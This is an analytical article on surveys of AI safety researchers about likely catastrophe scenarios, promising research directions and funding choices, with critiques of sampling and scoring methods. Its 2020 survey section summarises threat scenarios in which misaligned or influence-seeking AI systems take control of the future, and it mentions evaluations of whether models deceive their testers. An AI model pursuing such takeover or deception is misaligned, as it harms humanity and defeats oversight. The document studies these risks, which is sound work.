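# Surveys of AI safety researchers on the most promising research directions and organisations

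## Why donors look to researchers' opinions, and how to read a survey

AI safety researchers try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, up to and including existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Since 2020, several teams have surveyed these researchers about which disasters they expect, which lines of work look promising and where more money should go. Donors have a particular reason to read the results. They give money to prevent a catastrophe, and if it does not happen, nobody can tell whether the organisation they funded prevented it, helped a little or made no difference.

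Donors to global health can rely on GiveWell, a charity evaluator that uses field trials to estimate how much good a dollar does. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for something similar, such as a rough estimate that $10 million to a given organisation would cut the risk of extinction from AI by 0.01 to 0.1%. Michael Dickens, who researches giving opportunities, replied that there is no AI safety GiveWell, because anyone making such an estimate would have to make up the inputs, readers would disagree about them, and different inputs would give a radically different answer. Dickens still thinks more people should try. Claire Zabel, who worked at GiveWell before moving to AI safety at the foundation Open Philanthropy, added that the field moves too fast for GiveWell's approach. GiveWell relies on studies such as a 2016 paper that,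 by Zabel's understanding, took eight years from start to publication. A direction in AI research can come into and go out of fashion in less time, and one election can ruin the prospects of a group that works with a single political party.

Market forces also don't eliminate nonprofits that fail. A company that meets no customer need eventually runs out of money, but a nonprofit can carry on as long as it has a compelling story for donors, as *What I didn't expect about being a funder* points out. Many donors know that they can't judge results well. Lewars (2026), in *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, cites a finding by the think tank Future Matters that 13 of 22 major donors could not tell whether work on AI policy achieves anything. The 13 included four of the six donors who worked at leading AI companies.

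Lewars, who advises large donors, thinks they give up too easily on monitoring the organisations they fund. Before sending the money, they could agree on a few targets with an organisation and have it estimate its chance of meeting each one, then check progress once a year. One grantee boasted of 20 policy recommendations and admitted only when questioned that just 20% of them had even partly succeeded. But Lewars grants that this monitoring doesn't measure impact. It can show that a group got its language into a bill, but not whether the bill makes a catastrophe less likely, which reasonable people disagree about.

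FutureSearch's *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* describes another substitute. The company used its own AI forecaster to assess 18 open funding proposals. For each, it estimated the chance that an outside body would take a costly, documented step based on the project's work by the end of 2028 if the donor gave nothing, part of the sum or all of it. For ControlAI, a campaign group, success meant getting 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the United States to back its statements, and the estimate rose from 39% with no donation to 70% with the full $1 million. For the research group Timaeus, success meant that two unaffiliated safety organisations or researchers would use or extend its methods, and the estimate rose only from 46% to 49%. FutureSearch notes that uptake is not the same as impact and that the outcomes are not equally valuable.

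Uptake does matter because, as Dickens argues in a review of the field for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, neither technical nor policy research reduces risk until governments and AI companies act on it. But both methods still need someone to judge whether the research was worth acting on, and the obvious people to ask are those who know the work.

Most of what AI safety grantmakers think is private. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guesses that there are 30 to 60 of them worldwide, and that together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Brooks (2026), in *We're building grantmaking.ai*, says they share their real opinions in conversations that new funders never hear, and is building a public database where experienced reviewers publish their picks. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* reports that about 20 hours of looking at nonprofits produced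 a shortlist of six that were seeking donations, but no confident way to rank them. It proposes a sidebar headed "What the experts say". For a donor without connections, a published survey is about the nearest thing to that sidebar, though the experts often work on the very things they are rating.

### What AI safety researchers work on

An AI safety researcher can be a programmer or a lawyer, and each survey team uses its own definition. Much of the technical work is on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Researchers divide this work into research directions, or agendas, each with a shared method or goal. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) gave respondents short descriptions of 105 technical areas. Four broad directions among them need explaining here.

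Interpretability is the attempt to understand what goes on inside an AI model. A modern model is an enormous set of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and researchers try to work out what those numbers represent and compute. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that traces the internal parts responsible for a given behaviour.

Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave. For example, they may test whether it could break into a computer network, deceive the people testing it, or help someone make a biological weapon.

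Scalable oversight deals with tasks that are too hard for a person to check directly. In one version, debate, two models criticise each other's reasoning and a human judge decides which has the better argument. Researchers hope that people will still be able to judge the arguments when they can no longer produce the answer themselves.

Theory covers attempts to build mathematical frameworks for proving that a system will behave safely, whereas a test can only show that it has behaved safely so far. Topics range from formal verification, which software engineers already use, to how a rational agent should reason about a world it is part of.

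Governance is work on laws, standards and institutions. People in the field write policy papers, draft bills and lobby for them, develop technical standards, bring together officials from different countries, and monitor whether AI companies keep their promises. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left governance out, so donors can't use their ranking to choose between governance and technical research.

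### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Donors would like to know which organisations do good work. Most surveys instead cover which disasters are likely, which research directions are promising, and where the next dollar should go. It takes some care not to treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability that each of five threat scenarios (described ways in which AI could lead to catastrophe) was the cause. In a comment below the write-up, Maxime Riché matched each scenario with a field of work that might prevent it, and calculated that, on importance alone, work on cooperation would be only about half as valuable as work on the hard version of alignment. Clarke objected that fields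 and scenarios don't match one to one, since better cooperation would probably make both war and misaligned AI less likely. Elsewhere, in the discussion of the survey on the forum LessWrong, its team said that they had never meant to find out what respondents thought of interventions.

Riché was not persuaded, and had a point, because donors have to compare broad fields somehow and crude comparisons take little effort. But even if every probability is right, it doesn't follow that donors should fund work on the most likely disaster. There may be no known way to prevent it, in which case money does more good against a less likely one.

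The question about directions comes closer to what a donor needs to know. In the survey behind AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, alignment researchers rated directions from very unpromising to very promising. But a respondent who rates a direction as promising might mean that success would matter a great deal, that success is likely, or that the direction is a good place for a young researcher to start a career.

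O'Brien and colleagues separated some of these meanings. They asked whether solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and separately whether another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The second question is a version of the next-dollar question, and a respondent can agree that an area is vital but deny that $10 million would bring measurable progress. Existing funding matters too, because more money adds little to a direction that already has all it can absorb, however promising it is.

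The sidebar proposed in *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* included one-click reactions for experts, one of which was "Right idea, wrong team". Surveys of research directions can't record that judgement. Donors who want named organisations mostly have to rely on lists published by individuals, such as *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025), which grew out of Zvi Mowshowitz's work as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In the discussion that Trazzi started, Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund offered a plausible reason why hardly anyone has surveyed the field about its organisations. AI safety is a tight-knit field in which impressions travel by word of mouth, and it takes a thick skin to publish criticism of people one knows.

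### From a list of names to a number

A survey starts from a sampling frame, the list of people who could have been invited. O'Brien and colleagues built theirs mainly from the first authors of key papers in each area, so people whose best work is in unpublished company documents were less likely to be on it. The choice of frame can change the results substantially. AE Studio also surveyed members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good, and found that they rated animal welfare as more promising than AI risk. A reply to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* cited larger and broader samples in which animal welfare came well behind AI risk.

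A survey's response rate is the share of invited people who answer. Clarke and colleagues invited 135 researchers and 75 responded, a rate of 56%. AE Studio recruited almost all of its respondents through posts on two public forums. Nobody knows how many researchers saw those posts, so its response rate can't be calculated.

A low response rate does little harm if the people who answer resemble those who don't. If they differ, the result is non-response bias. The blogger Scott Alexander suggests in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that AI experts who found the whole subject stupid may not have answered early surveys about catastrophe, which would have made the profession look more worried than it was. Even when the response rate is high, people may be less than candid. One researcher recalled, in the comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, feeling a little uneasy about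 giving honest probabilities in an August 2020 survey.

Most of the answers come on a Likert scale, a row of ordered options such as strongly disagree, disagree, neutral, agree and strongly agree. Survey teams often turn these into numbers. O'Brien and colleagues scored their options from 1 to 5, and AE Studio gave each direction between −2 and +2 points per respondent and added them up. This scoring assumes that the step from neutral to agree is as large as the step from agree to strongly agree, and it can hide disagreement. If two people strongly agree and two strongly disagree, the average on a five-point scale is 3, the same as for four neutral answers. When only three or four people rate an item, one changed answer can move it a long way up or down a ranking.

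Marginal value is the good that the next dollar or the next person does, as opposed to the average or the total. Donors care about marginal value, but surveys do not always measure it. In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, Alexander asked respondents to compare the value of various goods with that of one extra graduate of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and specified a graduate "at the center, not the margin". One commenter pointed out that the extra person whom a bigger budget lets in will usually be weaker than the typical graduate, so a high value on the typical graduate does not show that the programme should expand. A commenter with inside knowledge of MATS replied that its mentors choose by different criteria and seldom compete for the same applicants, which would make the drop in quality small. That may well be true of MATS, but a donor would have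 to check whether it is true of every other programme.

The main surveys, with the question or questions that each team asked, are these:

- 2020: Clarke and colleagues asked researchers in AI safety and governance which threat scenario would be to blame if AI caused an existential catastrophe.
- 2021: Rob Bensinger, in *Existential risk from AI survey results*, asked how probable an existential catastrophe from AI is overall.
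- 2024: Euan McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) drew on interviews about how AI could cause a disaster and what to do about it. The part on remedies, *What should AI safety be trying to achieve*, includes a question about which research direction would reduce existential risk the most. McLean warns that the interviewees were not a representative sample.
- 2024: AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research, asked alignment researchers which directions are promising and what they thought their colleagues would say.
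- 2024: Alexander asked blog readers with experience in alignment, and especially in grantmaking, how many researchers a journalist, a think tank or a million dollars is worth.
- 2025: O'Brien and colleagues, most of whose lead team came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy or worked independently, asked specialists to rate technical areas for importance and tractability.
- 2026: the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk asked attendees how likely catastrophe is, when they expect human-level AI, and which risks and fields should get more resources or fewer.

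## Which disasters researchers expect: the surveys of 2020 and 2021

By 2020, people who feared an AI catastrophe no longer agreed on what it would look like. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had described the original scenario, in which a machine rapidly becomes far more intelligent than people and takes over. Critics had pointed out flaws in it, and other writers had proposed alternatives, mostly in blog posts. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett wanted to find out which scenarios leading researchers believed, so that the field would know which to study further.

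### Five scenarios and "other"

In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers, at leading safety and governance organisations or working independently, and received 75 answers. Clarke and colleagues described five scenarios:

- "Superintelligence", named after Bostrom's book: a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and the future contains very little of what people value.
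- Influence-seeking AI, from an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano: training accidentally produces many AI systems that want influence, and once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, leaving humans extinct or powerless.
- Easy-to-measure goals, from the same essay: AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
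- War: developments in AI aggravate a conflict between humans, who then bring about the catastrophe themselves, for example with nuclear weapons.
- Misuse: someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside a war of that kind.

The easy-to-measure scenario is the hardest to picture. Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives the example of a robot policeman that is ordered to reduce the crime rate and responds by making it as hard as possible for people to report crimes.

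Respondents were asked to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and then to put a probability on each scenario and on a sixth option called "other scenarios". A researcher who gave war 12.5%, and who put the chance of any AI catastrophe at 10%, would therefore put the chance that an AI-related war ruins humanity's future at 1.25%. The supposition let optimists and pessimists answer the same question, although their estimates of the overall risk ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

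The five scenarios received similar probabilities overall, although few researchers thought them about equally likely. The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five and 20% for "other". The means were between 15% and 18% for the five and 25% for "other". Almost all respondents (96%) gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, and 64% gave 10% or less to at least three. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

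For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. The average distance from the mean was 13 percentage points, nearly half of the roughly 28 points it would have been if the respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option. Respondents were also unsure of their own answers. The median respondent rated their certainty at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the kind of certainty people have about a fair die).

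Some of the disagreement was between professions. People in policy worried more about war and misuse, and technical people worried more about alignment failures. Alexander estimated the difference by eye from the survey's graphs as roughly 10% versus 15%, which is too small to explain why some people gave a scenario 70% and others almost nothing.

The high figure for "other" makes the results harder to act on. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, but most of those scenarios had no public write-up, so donors would struggle to fund work to prevent them.

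Of the respondents, 69% had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence", the field's founding scenario, since their first year of work in it. Clarke and colleagues suggest that respondents may have come to expect some other disaster to happen first. Almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Because the probabilities had to sum to 100%, giving some to new scenarios left less for the old ones.

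Researchers were also still worried about misaligned AI in general. The median respondent put a total of 50% on the three scenarios in which AI systems with the wrong goals take control of the future. Adding the three published medians gives 37.5% at most, which understates that total by at least a quarter, because the sum of the medians need not equal the median of respondents' totals.

The definition of an AI catastrophe was also confusing. It covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Read literally, this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI would have prevented if someone had built it in time. When a commenter pointed this out, the team replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have told respondents so. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them. The confusion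 probably didn't change the estimates much, but a single probability that covers both too much AI and too little is a poor guide to dealing with either, because they call for opposite remedies.

The team also asked how likely an AI catastrophe was overall, and got a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. Respondents then estimated the risk if people sympathetic to effective altruism and related movements put no further money or work into AI safety and governance. The median rose to 25% and the mean to 32%. If the same people answered both questions, the means imply that they expected all this future work to reduce the risk by nine percentage points on average. That would be a very large reduction, but the people who estimated it do this work themselves. The estimate also covers everything the movement will ever do in the field, so donors can't use it to work out what the next million dollars would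 achieve or where to spend it.

### Bensinger's two questions

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 answered. The recipients worked at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and several other organisations. Bensinger worked at MIRI, a nonprofit whose researchers are unusually pessimistic about AI.

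The survey described in *Existential risk from AI survey results* asked two questions about how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been". The first asked about this happening because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the second because of "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

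According to a note, respondents should answer the first question by comparison with a world that makes a huge effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working on technical safety for 200 years before anyone builds highly capable AI. Respondents who think such an effort would prevent every alignment failure should give similar answers to both questions, while those who think developers would ignore the results should give a higher answer to the second.

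The mean answers were about 30% and 40%, and the medians 20% and 30%. MIRI's staff stood well apart from everyone else who named an employer:

| Respondents | First question, mean | First question, median | Second question, mean | Second question, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 44 | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| MIRI (5 people) | 70% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Other named employers (22 people) | 19% | 10% | 28% | 26% |

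Without those five people, the overall means would drop to about 25% and 35%. Another 17 respondents named no employer, and some of them may also have worked at MIRI.

The comments are more useful to a donor than the averages. One respondent answered 20% and 90%, explaining that enough technical research was necessary but the world also needed a major effort on a far wider range of things. Another, who answered 20% and 50%, attributed the gap to work on how AI is deployed, which didn't seem to count as technical research. A donor who agrees with either respondent has a reason to look beyond technical work. The comments also show how much the answers depended on interpretation. One respondent answered 15% to the first question, but would have answered about 30% if the researchers in the imagined world built the AI themselves instead of handing a blueprint to somebody else.

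In 2017, after talking to a researcher outside MIRI, Bensinger guessed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would answer more than 10% to something close to the first question. Among respondents who named one of those organisations and did technical or strategy research, 11 of 19 (58%) did so. Bensinger reported that the prediction had been wrong, and thought that opinion might have shifted since 2017 but that the original claim now looked doubtful too.

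Other people made forecasts in the days before the results came out. MichaelA, a forum user who kept a database of published estimates of existential risk, expected a mean of 14% and a median of 6% on the first question, less than half the true figures. He or she correctly predicted that MIRI would be far more worried than the rest, but guessed too low for both groups. One well-informed person had therefore overestimated how worried these researchers were and another had underestimated it, which is a decent argument for surveying them, even with a rough survey.

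The much higher answers in 2021 are harder to explain. Bensinger's second question covered only failures of AI to do what its deployers intended, yet its median answer was 30%. The 2020 median was 10% for AI catastrophes of every kind, including war and misuse. The narrower category can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the two surveys must have differed in their respondents or their questions.

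The respondents and the question both differed between the two surveys. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer in 2021, but only 1 of 43 in 2020. Respondents in 2020 picked from a list with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal, whereas in 2021 Bensinger asked for a number. Respondents in 2021 may also have known that Bensinger thought the risk was high, and leaned towards agreeing with him.

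There may have been pressure in the opposite direction in 2020. The researcher who later recalled feeling uneasy about that survey worried that high numbers would make the community look a bit weird, and felt odd giving 65% to things that respected colleagues would probably give 10%. This respondent gave the true numbers anyway, so the account is evidence of pressure but not that it distorted the result. MichaelA also pointed out that if people hide their pessimism in public, anonymous surveys should produce higher numbers than signed estimates, but three earlier anonymous surveys had come out well below Bensinger's.

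Shah (2021), in *[AN #152]: How we’ve overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*, a newsletter issue that covered both surveys, called Bensinger's numbers "ridiculously non-robust" and asked readers not to say that experts predict a 30% chance of doom. Shah had given feedback on the questions and was not a hostile critic. The advice seems right. The surveys show that many people in the field thought the risk was substantial but disagreed widely about its size, so a donor shouldn't rely on any single figure from either.

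### From a likely disaster to a field worth funding

Neither team asked what anyone should fund, but in 2023 Maxime Riché worked backwards from the disasters to possible remedies. Riché estimated that cooperation was about half as valuable as hard alignment work, and that work on an easier, partial kind of alignment was as valuable as the hard kind.

Besides the lack of a one-to-one match between fields and scenarios, Clarke objected that the respondents had been very unsure and that the scenarios overlapped. Clarke also thought that "improving cooperation" was too abstract to rate at all, and that comparing specific plans would be much more useful.

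Riché had decent answers to some of this. Respondents' uncertainty is a reason to spread money across several fields and look for better estimates, but not to discard the existing ones when nothing more reliable is available. Riché also saw little overlap between the three misalignment scenarios and those involving war or misuse. Riché then asked whether the survey at least supported the weaker conclusion that technical alignment, governance, cooperation and the prevention of misuse are all within a factor of ten of one another in importance.

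The medians are close together because very different opinions among researchers cancel out. A respondent who gives misuse 70% and war 5%, for example, considers misuse fourteen times as likely. Averaging these opinions makes sense for a donor who has no idea whom to believe and might well spread the money around, but one who has read the arguments and finds one camp more convincing has little reason to fund the average.

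Even the weaker conclusion depends on assigning each scenario to a field, and that assignment can be badly wrong. Suppose a donor can spend $10 million on either a new alignment technique or an agreement between rival governments not to race each other. The numbers below are invented and are in percentage points of the total risk from AI.

| Scenario | Share of total risk | Removed by the technique | Removed by the agreement |
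|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over | 60 | 3 | 2 |
| War | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Misuse | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 3 | 4 |

The agreement removes 4 points of risk and the technique removes 3. Two of the agreement's points are war risk, and the other two are takeover risk, because governments that are in less of a hurry have more time to test their AI systems. A donor who counts only the war risk might therefore choose the technique. One who classes the agreement under war and goes by likelihood will think it a third as important as the technique. If the agreement cost $20 million, the technique would be the better choice, even though the likelihoods of the three scenarios would be the same.

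A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 specialists in three rounds, and showed them one another's answers and reasons between rounds so that they could revise their own. For each of 24 risks, specialists who knew the subject estimated the probability of catastrophic harm within five years, first if companies and governments carried on as before, and then if they made pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Catastrophic harm meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

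The concentration of power started at 18%, slightly above competitive racing between AI developers at 17%. With the efforts in place, it fell only to 11%, while racing fell to 7%. This difference could easily be noise, since the margins of error were wide and respondents may have imagined quite different policies. Like Clarke, Saeri and colleagues note that risks overlap. One AI model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard on that model can reduce several risks at once. They did not ask which safeguards would work or how tractable each risk was, and they warn that their ranking reflects only perceived danger.

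### What later surveys cover

Both surveys predate the release of ChatGPT, the first by more than two years. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, warns that results from even a few years ago may no longer hold, because AI and opinions about it have changed so quickly.

Field asked 111 AI experts about the beliefs behind their disagreement over AI risk, and found that the least worried were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI was 1.57, compared with 3.57 for people in industry. But only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship, so the survey is better evidence of why outsiders are sceptical than of what safety researchers believe.

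A survey from late 2022 was much more relevant to donors. For *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) wrote to 229 people who knew about AI governance and received 107 answers. They asked how respondents would feel about money going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", which they defined as more specific than reducing the risk of AI accidents but less specific than a particular project. This partly provides the concrete comparisons that Clarke wanted. MichaelA and MaxRa also asked about the overall risk of existential catastrophe, as did the organisers of the later 2026 summit, who asked their own questions about resources too.

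## Rating research directions in an open forum survey, 2024

Donors reading the 2020 and 2021 surveys had to work out for themselves which research might prevent which disaster. In early 2024, AE Studio asked alignment researchers directly how promising they found the main lines of technical work. AE Studio is a software consultancy of about 120 people that spends its profits on alignment research. It had a stake in the results because it specialises in "neglected approaches", meaning ideas that it thinks the rest of the field has overlooked.

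Berg (2024), in *Survey for alignment researchers*, invited responses on LessWrong on 3 February. AE Studio said the form would take 10 to 15 minutes and promised each respondent a personal report comparing them with the field and a $40 donation to an AI safety organisation of their choice. At about the same time, it ran a companion survey of effective altruists, which it also advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum. By 9 March the surveys had raised about $10,000 in donations, and AE Studio stopped donating for new responses.

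About 125 people filled in the alignment survey. Only grant-funded alignment researchers qualified for the donation, but AE Studio kept the other respondents in its analysis. Much of the form consisted of standard questionnaires on personality, moral values, self-control and appetite for risk, which respondents completed before the questions about alignment.

### The ranking

AE Studio took its research directions from an existing catalogue, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, which sorts technical work into a few broad groups. Respondents rated each from very unpromising (−2 points) to very promising (+2), so with 125 respondents a direction's total could fall anywhere between −250 and +250. The order, from the top, was:

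1. Evaluations and interpretability, which both aim to understand the models that already exist.
2. Other work on controlling or editing models, such as preventing deception, fine-tuning a model, or making sure that it keeps its goals in unfamiliar situations.
3. Getting AI to solve the problem. The best-known example was superalignment, OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do much of the alignment research.
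4. Theory, which here includes corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or switch it off.

AE Studio published the totals as a chart and gave only their order in the text. The anonymised answers and the analysis code are public in a repository called *alignment survey dashboard*.

Theory ranked last, but many respondents could still have been enthusiastic about it. For example, if 30 of 125 respondents had rated theory very promising, 60 somewhat unpromising and 35 neutral (these numbers are invented), its total would be zero even though almost a quarter of them gave it the top rating. A donor looking for a few excellent theorists to fund would want to know about those 30 people, but couldn't learn about them from the total.

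The groups are also very broad. AE Studio's summary names tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon and studies of a model's inner workings together as the favourites, though the two have little in common as things to fund. And "promising" can mean several things, so even a clear lead for one group would not show that it should get any additional funding.

### Predicting what colleagues think

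After giving their own opinions, respondents predicted how the alignment community as a whole would answer the same questions. For the research directions, these predictions closely matched respondents' actual opinions, and AE Studio called the predictions "impressively accurate".

Respondents were much worse at predicting their colleagues' views on other subjects. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a later post from the company, reports that about 70% of respondents disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also make AI more capable. They had expected their colleagues to be far more hostile to such research. They also wrongly thought that most of their colleagues expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, within five years.

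Respondents mispredicted their colleagues' views on AGI, so their success in predicting the ranking of research directions suggests that the ranking was common knowledge. Alternatively, they may have assumed that other people agreed with them. If everyone did this, fans of theory would predict a high rating for it and sceptics a low one, and the average prediction would exactly match the average rating even though nobody knew anyone else's views. Respondents can't have done this on every question, or they would have predicted views on AGI correctly too. The public data could help to settle whether they did it for research directions, because fans and sceptics of theory should have made similar predictions if they knew the consensus.

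If researchers accurately predicted the ranking of research directions, they knew which research their colleagues liked. In early 2024, they could have read the same forum posts and job adverts, and predicted the same ranking equally well, whether interpretability will make advanced AI safe or turn out to be a dead end. A donor therefore can't use the accuracy of these predictions to judge whether interpretability will work. Only research results can show that, and interpretability has since produced some.

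Because this consensus is so familiar, the 125 answers may also be much weaker evidence than 125 independent judgements. In their written comments, respondents described the field as small, insular and too influenced by a few thought leaders. (Because AE Studio had strong opinions of its own on the questions, it had a language model summarise these comments.) If many respondents took their view of interpretability from the same few people, the survey counted those people's opinion many times.

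Respondents' temperament may also have influenced their ratings. AE Studio found that a statistical model could predict their opinions on alignment better than chance from their personality and values scores. The most useful score for predicting ratings of work on controlling AI was the respondent's own self-control. People who preferred a smaller sum of money now to a larger one later also rated theory somewhat higher, though the correlation was only 0.19. The survey was exploratory and allowed many comparisons between traits and opinions, so some correlations of this size will be flukes.

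The comparison of opinions with predictions did not turn up a direction that researchers privately rated much higher than its reputation. Finding one could have been very useful to donors. A donor with friends in the field could probably have got the same ranking by asking any one of them, but the survey was still worth having for donors without such friends.

### "Not on track"

Respondents were more pessimistic about the field as a whole. Most did not believe that alignment research was on track to solve alignment before AGI. AE Studio reports on its website that fewer than one in ten thought today's methods would do so. Respondents also doubted that current research covered the plausible approaches well.

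These answers limit how a donor can use the ranking, because most respondents thought the research they were ranking was not enough as a whole. If the field is behind because too few people work on evaluations and interpretability, more money should go to the highest-ranked directions. If it is behind because researchers are pursuing the wrong directions, the money should go to something ranked lower or missing from the list. The answers about coverage weakly favour the second explanation, because an approach can be plausible enough to count as a gap and still be less promising than more work on interpretability.

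Solving alignment is also a high bar, and a donor who wants to reduce the risk somewhat doesn't need the field to be on track for a complete solution. Respondents were more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be, and AE Studio ended its write-up by encouraging researchers to continue with that in mind. Some of the more than nine in ten who didn't agree may also have chosen the neutral option on the five-point scale rather than disagreeing.

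### Who filled in the form

One critic started the survey but gave up because it seemed long, many of the compulsory questions were of no interest, and the critic couldn't imagine a little-known company new to the field attracting a useful set of respondents. The critic guessed that those who finished were mostly junior people who were less involved in the field and valued their time less, and that the "org leaders" among them probably ran small or informal organisations. The critic admitted that this was speculation, written in haste.

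AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Its write-up had already reported that 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, and had listed employers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

AE Studio was right that a guess made halfway through a form is poor evidence about who finished it, but its figures don't fully answer the criticism. Funding "of some form" shows that most respondents weren't hobbyists, but it includes both a beginner's first small grant and a senior salary at Anthropic. The 18% comes to about 22 people, and the figure doesn't show how large their organisations were, which was the critic's point. The list of employers is even weaker evidence, because a single respondent would have been enough to put OpenAI on it. Google DeepMind and MIRI, whose staff Bensinger had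 surveyed in 2021, are not on the list, although respondents didn't have to name their employer.

Some of AE Studio's own numbers support the critic. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. But the field itself may have been that junior in early 2024. One reader asked how many alignment researchers there were and what share of them the survey had reached. Without those numbers, readers can't tell whether the sample was more junior than the field as a whole.

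The complaint about length has some support from another respondent, who timed the survey at 30 minutes, though skipping the optional written questions would have cut that to about 15. AE Studio pointed out that $40 for 15 minutes is $160 an hour, equivalent to a salary of roughly $330,000 a year. That is a decent argument that busy researchers should have taken part, but it doesn't answer the critic's claim that they hadn't.

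The donation may have skewed the sample in a different way. One respondent wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had heard about the survey in the chat group of AI Safety Camp, a research programme whose funding was in doubt at the time. They filled in the form largely for the $40 and were unsure whether they counted as an alignment researcher. AI Safety Camp received more of the donations than any other organisation. AE Studio replied that only 7 of the 124 participants had said they were involved with the camp. Naming an affiliation was optional, so the true number could be higher.

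The make-up of the sample clearly affected some results. The same respondent found in the public data that about 55% of those who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't, so a survey with more established researchers would have reported less support.

The ranking of directions looks more reliable. AE Studio says that its main results hold when it filters the sample in various ways. A representative of the training programme MATS provided a partial outside check, reporting that its applicants and prospective mentors for summer 2024 had similar priorities. They put understanding existing models first, controlling AI or getting it to solve the problem next, and theory last. Mentors are not beginners, so the order probably doesn't just reflect who happened to see a forum post. But MATS and AE Studio drew on much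 the same community, so their agreement is further evidence of that community's preferences, which were not in doubt.

Choosing the respondents by hand can also go wrong. In 2026 CaML, a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, put the same statements to a panel of 14 named researchers and to anyone who chose to vote on the Effective Altruism Forum. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports the results on a scale from −5 to +5. One statement was that, at the margin, work on the risk of astronomical suffering is more important than work on existential risk. The panel leaned towards agreeing (+1.2) and forum voters towards disagreeing (−1.2).

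The panel was probably less typical of the field than AE Studio's volunteers had been, so the difference between the two groups may not show experts correcting amateurs. Howie Lempel, commenting below the post, counted about five panellists who seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience and at least two more with a particular interest in suffering. He argued that nobody would say close to half of the core researchers in alignment work on such things, and CaML conceded the point was fair.

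### A company with a favourite

AE Studio says it adopted its neglected-approaches agenda in 2022, well before the survey. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) interpreted the results as further support for this agenda. They suspected that researchers favoured evaluations and interpretability because progress there is tangible, measurable and prestigious, and that the field had settled on a "local optimum", the best option within easy reach but not the best overall.

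That may be right, but the survey isn't evidence for it, because we can't tell people's reasons from their ratings. Measurable progress is also a legitimate reason to like a direction, since it sometimes lets donors see what their money achieved.

Respondents did not say that current research covered the plausible approaches well. This gives AE Studio's agenda some support, because that answer would have counted against it. The ranking was much less likely to count against the agenda. Berg and colleagues expected neglected approaches to fall into the theory group, so a high rating for theory would have counted as evidence that researchers shared the company's enthusiasm, and the low rating counted as evidence that the work was neglected.

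AE Studio's work may not belong with theory. *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in a later catalogue of research agendas, describes the company as searching for overlooked empirical ideas and prototyping them, and lists its general approach as engineering. If that description is better, a donor can't infer anything about AE Studio from theory's last place.

AE Studio also has an argument for its approach that does not depend on the survey. It says that each neglected idea may have only a small chance of being the one that matters, but that backing many of them makes it far more likely that one will work. The size of the increase depends on each idea's chance of success. Twenty independent ideas with a 1% chance each give an 18% chance of at least one success, while twenty with a 0.1% chance each give 2%. The ideas may also share a flaw that could make them all fail. A donor would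 need some estimate of these chances, which a rating of "somewhat promising" for a whole group of directions doesn't provide.

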